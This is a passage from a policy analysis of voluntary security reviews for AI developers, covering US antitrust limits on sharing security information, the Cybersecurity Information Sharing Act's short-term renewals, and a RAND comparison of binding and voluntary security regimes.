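Merrow would also agree not to mention the review in advertising or sales documents, and the secretariat would publicly correct any claim that Merrow had passed. Customers who want a certificate could ask for an audit against a published standard, carried out by people other than the reviewers. Such audits would also need care, because certification can miss serious problems. According to Mitch and colleagues, independent tests found that some of the scanning tools used to certify the security of payment card systems regularly missed known flaws, so companies sometimes received certificates despite serious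 unrepaired weaknesses.

These limits make the review less attractive to Merrow, because good publicity is one of the main rewards for hosting. An insurer or government buyer could offer a different reward by dealing only with developers that host regular reviews, without asking to see the findings. Developers would then have a reason to invite the team but less reason to hide things from it.

### What competition law allows

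American competition law, mainly the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that compare ways of spotting stolen passwords are unlikely to break it, but a conversation about security can stray into business plans. For example, an engineer who says her company needs a second secure data centre by March may reveal when it will finish its next model. Using outside reviewers reduces this risk, though a reviewer who passed release plans from one developer to another could cause the same problem.

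Agreements between developers carry more antitrust risk than advice. Six developers may discuss how to reach SL4, but if they agree that none will release a new model until all six have reached it, they have restricted what customers can buy, even if their only motive is security.

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, issued a statement that well-designed exchanges of cybersecurity threat information were unlikely to raise competition concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covers technical matters such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, costs or strategic plans. It does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate over capabilities or release dates. It is also unclear whether the statement covers all the advice in a security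 review, such as how to vet new staff, though such advice rarely affects competition.

For other joint work, companies used to rely on guidelines the DOJ and FTC issued in 2000. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* explains how the guidelines set out the agencies' approach to judging joint ventures and exchanges of information, and described "safety zones" in which companies could expect to be left alone. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover, with comments due by 24 April (DLA Piper, 2026). The FTC listed information and data sharing as a possible subject. The agencies do not appear to have published a replacement.

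New guidance may not give developers much latitude. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia told the federal agencies that they opposed industry-specific exceptions and named information sharing as a subject needing attention, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. States can bring their own competition cases, so a developer cannot rely only on the federal agencies.

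Much of the recent argument concerns a different request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have sought a broad exemption so that they can slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

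Stanley Woodward, who now runs that division, said in September that the government was considering whether to update the 2014 statement for AI. He offered to meet any leading laboratory with concerns, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had yet asked to meet him.

Developers that wanted to start a review scheme could first ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement under antitrust law. Phelan, Folio and Worth (2026) report in *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* that the department has resumed issuing these letters. A letter would reassure cautious lawyers, but it would not stop a state or a smaller competitor from suing.

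Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or letters of this kind. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts. But it had asked them about coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is legally much riskier than comparing security practices. If the law can allow some coordination on releases, it should also allow a narrow security review. Developers left out of the scheme might still complain if buyers began to require participation, so any developer should be able to join on the same terms.

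### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection than a policy statement. It allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and with one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability, exemption from freedom of information requests and safeguards for legal privilege among the Act's benefits. The American Public Power Association adds that it gives limited antitrust protection.

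The Act would probably cover only part of what Merrow's reviewers found. If a storage program let outsiders in without a password, a description of the flaw would probably count as an indicator, and a setting that fixed it would be a defensive measure. A finding that managers approve their friends' requests for access looks more like advice on management, so the Act might not protect a company that shares it.

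Congress has also made the Act unreliable by renewing it for short periods. It was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The latest extension, part of a temporary spending law that President Trump signed on 3 September (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*), lasts until 11 December 2026. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) still gave that expiry date on 23 November.

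The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to support the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate had not begun to debate its version of the bill. Federal News Network describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, as the main obstacle to a separate long-term renewal, because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech.

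Sharing would remain legal if the Act lapsed again, but companies would lose its protection and their lawyers might advise them to stop. Business groups have warned that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software flaws. A review scheme for AI developers should therefore work without the Act. Merrow's mostly does, because its report stays with Merrow and only warnings about particular flaws go to other companies.

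### RAND's comparison of binding and voluntary schemes

Mitch and colleagues looked at how the United States gets companies in other industries to protect dangerous or sensitive things. They count seven sets of rules, which cover:

- high-risk chemical plants
- the electric grid
- nuclear power plants
- contractors that handle classified information
- contractors that handle other sensitive defence information
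- health records
- payment cards

They also draw on an eighth, FedRAMP, through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. They interviewed 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, though few of them worked at AI companies at the time.

From this they developed four options for AI and rated each one.

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
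|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Security approval as a condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The fourth option includes shared intelligence, joint work on standards, and access to government testers and staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues rate it lowest for security because each company would choose its own practices, and improvements would reach only the companies that sought help. A developer in a race may regard security as a cost its competitors are avoiding. Industry certification scores slightly better because companies would have a common standard, but the organisers might have to keep it easy enough for companies to join. Merrow's review belongs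 with the fourth option, although outside reviewers and a fixed date for their return would make it stricter than most self-regulation.

The ratings are judgements, and by its own account the study had too little public data to tell which regimes produce the best security. Some of the binding rules it cites have also worked badly. The number of staff investigating breaches of the health privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose sharply. Congress let the authority for the chemical plant rules expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. A strict AI law could fail in the same ways if it had too few inspectors or were allowed to expire.

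### Would voluntary reviews delay binding rules?

Supporters of starting with voluntary reviews can argue that three developers could agree to host them next year without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The reviewers would learn which measures are practical, and a future regulator could hire some of these reviewers. Companies might also admit more to advisers than to inspectors who can fine them.

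Opponents fear that companies would use the reviews to argue that no law is needed. The developers with the weakest security could skip the reviews and still benefit from the industry's improved reputation. One expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not keep the public safe, and wanted binding rules in advance.

The history of the American electric grid supports both sides. In 1965 a blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States, and the industry responded with voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. The industry body in charge, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, eventually asked for legal powers. Congress agreed in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The industry's voluntary work gave the government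 standards that it could make binding, but this took forty years and a second disaster. AI developers may not have that long, and they cannot reverse a theft of model weights the way a power company can restore electricity.

A voluntary scheme is therefore a better first step if it has a deadline. The organisers could publish a list of the developers that have hosted a review without revealing any weaknesses the reviews found. If some leading developers hadn't hosted one after two years, legislators would have good evidence that the voluntary approach had failed. The founding agreement could also state that hosting a review does not excuse a developer from any legal duty.

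Congress could also require every developer of high-risk models to host a review each year and carry out the urgent recommendations, while the report would stay with the company. This would bring in reluctant developers, although some would tell the reviewers as little as possible. The government would still need its own inspectors to enforce a minimum standard. They should be different people from the reviewers, because engineers will say less about a broken alarm to someone who could later fine their company.
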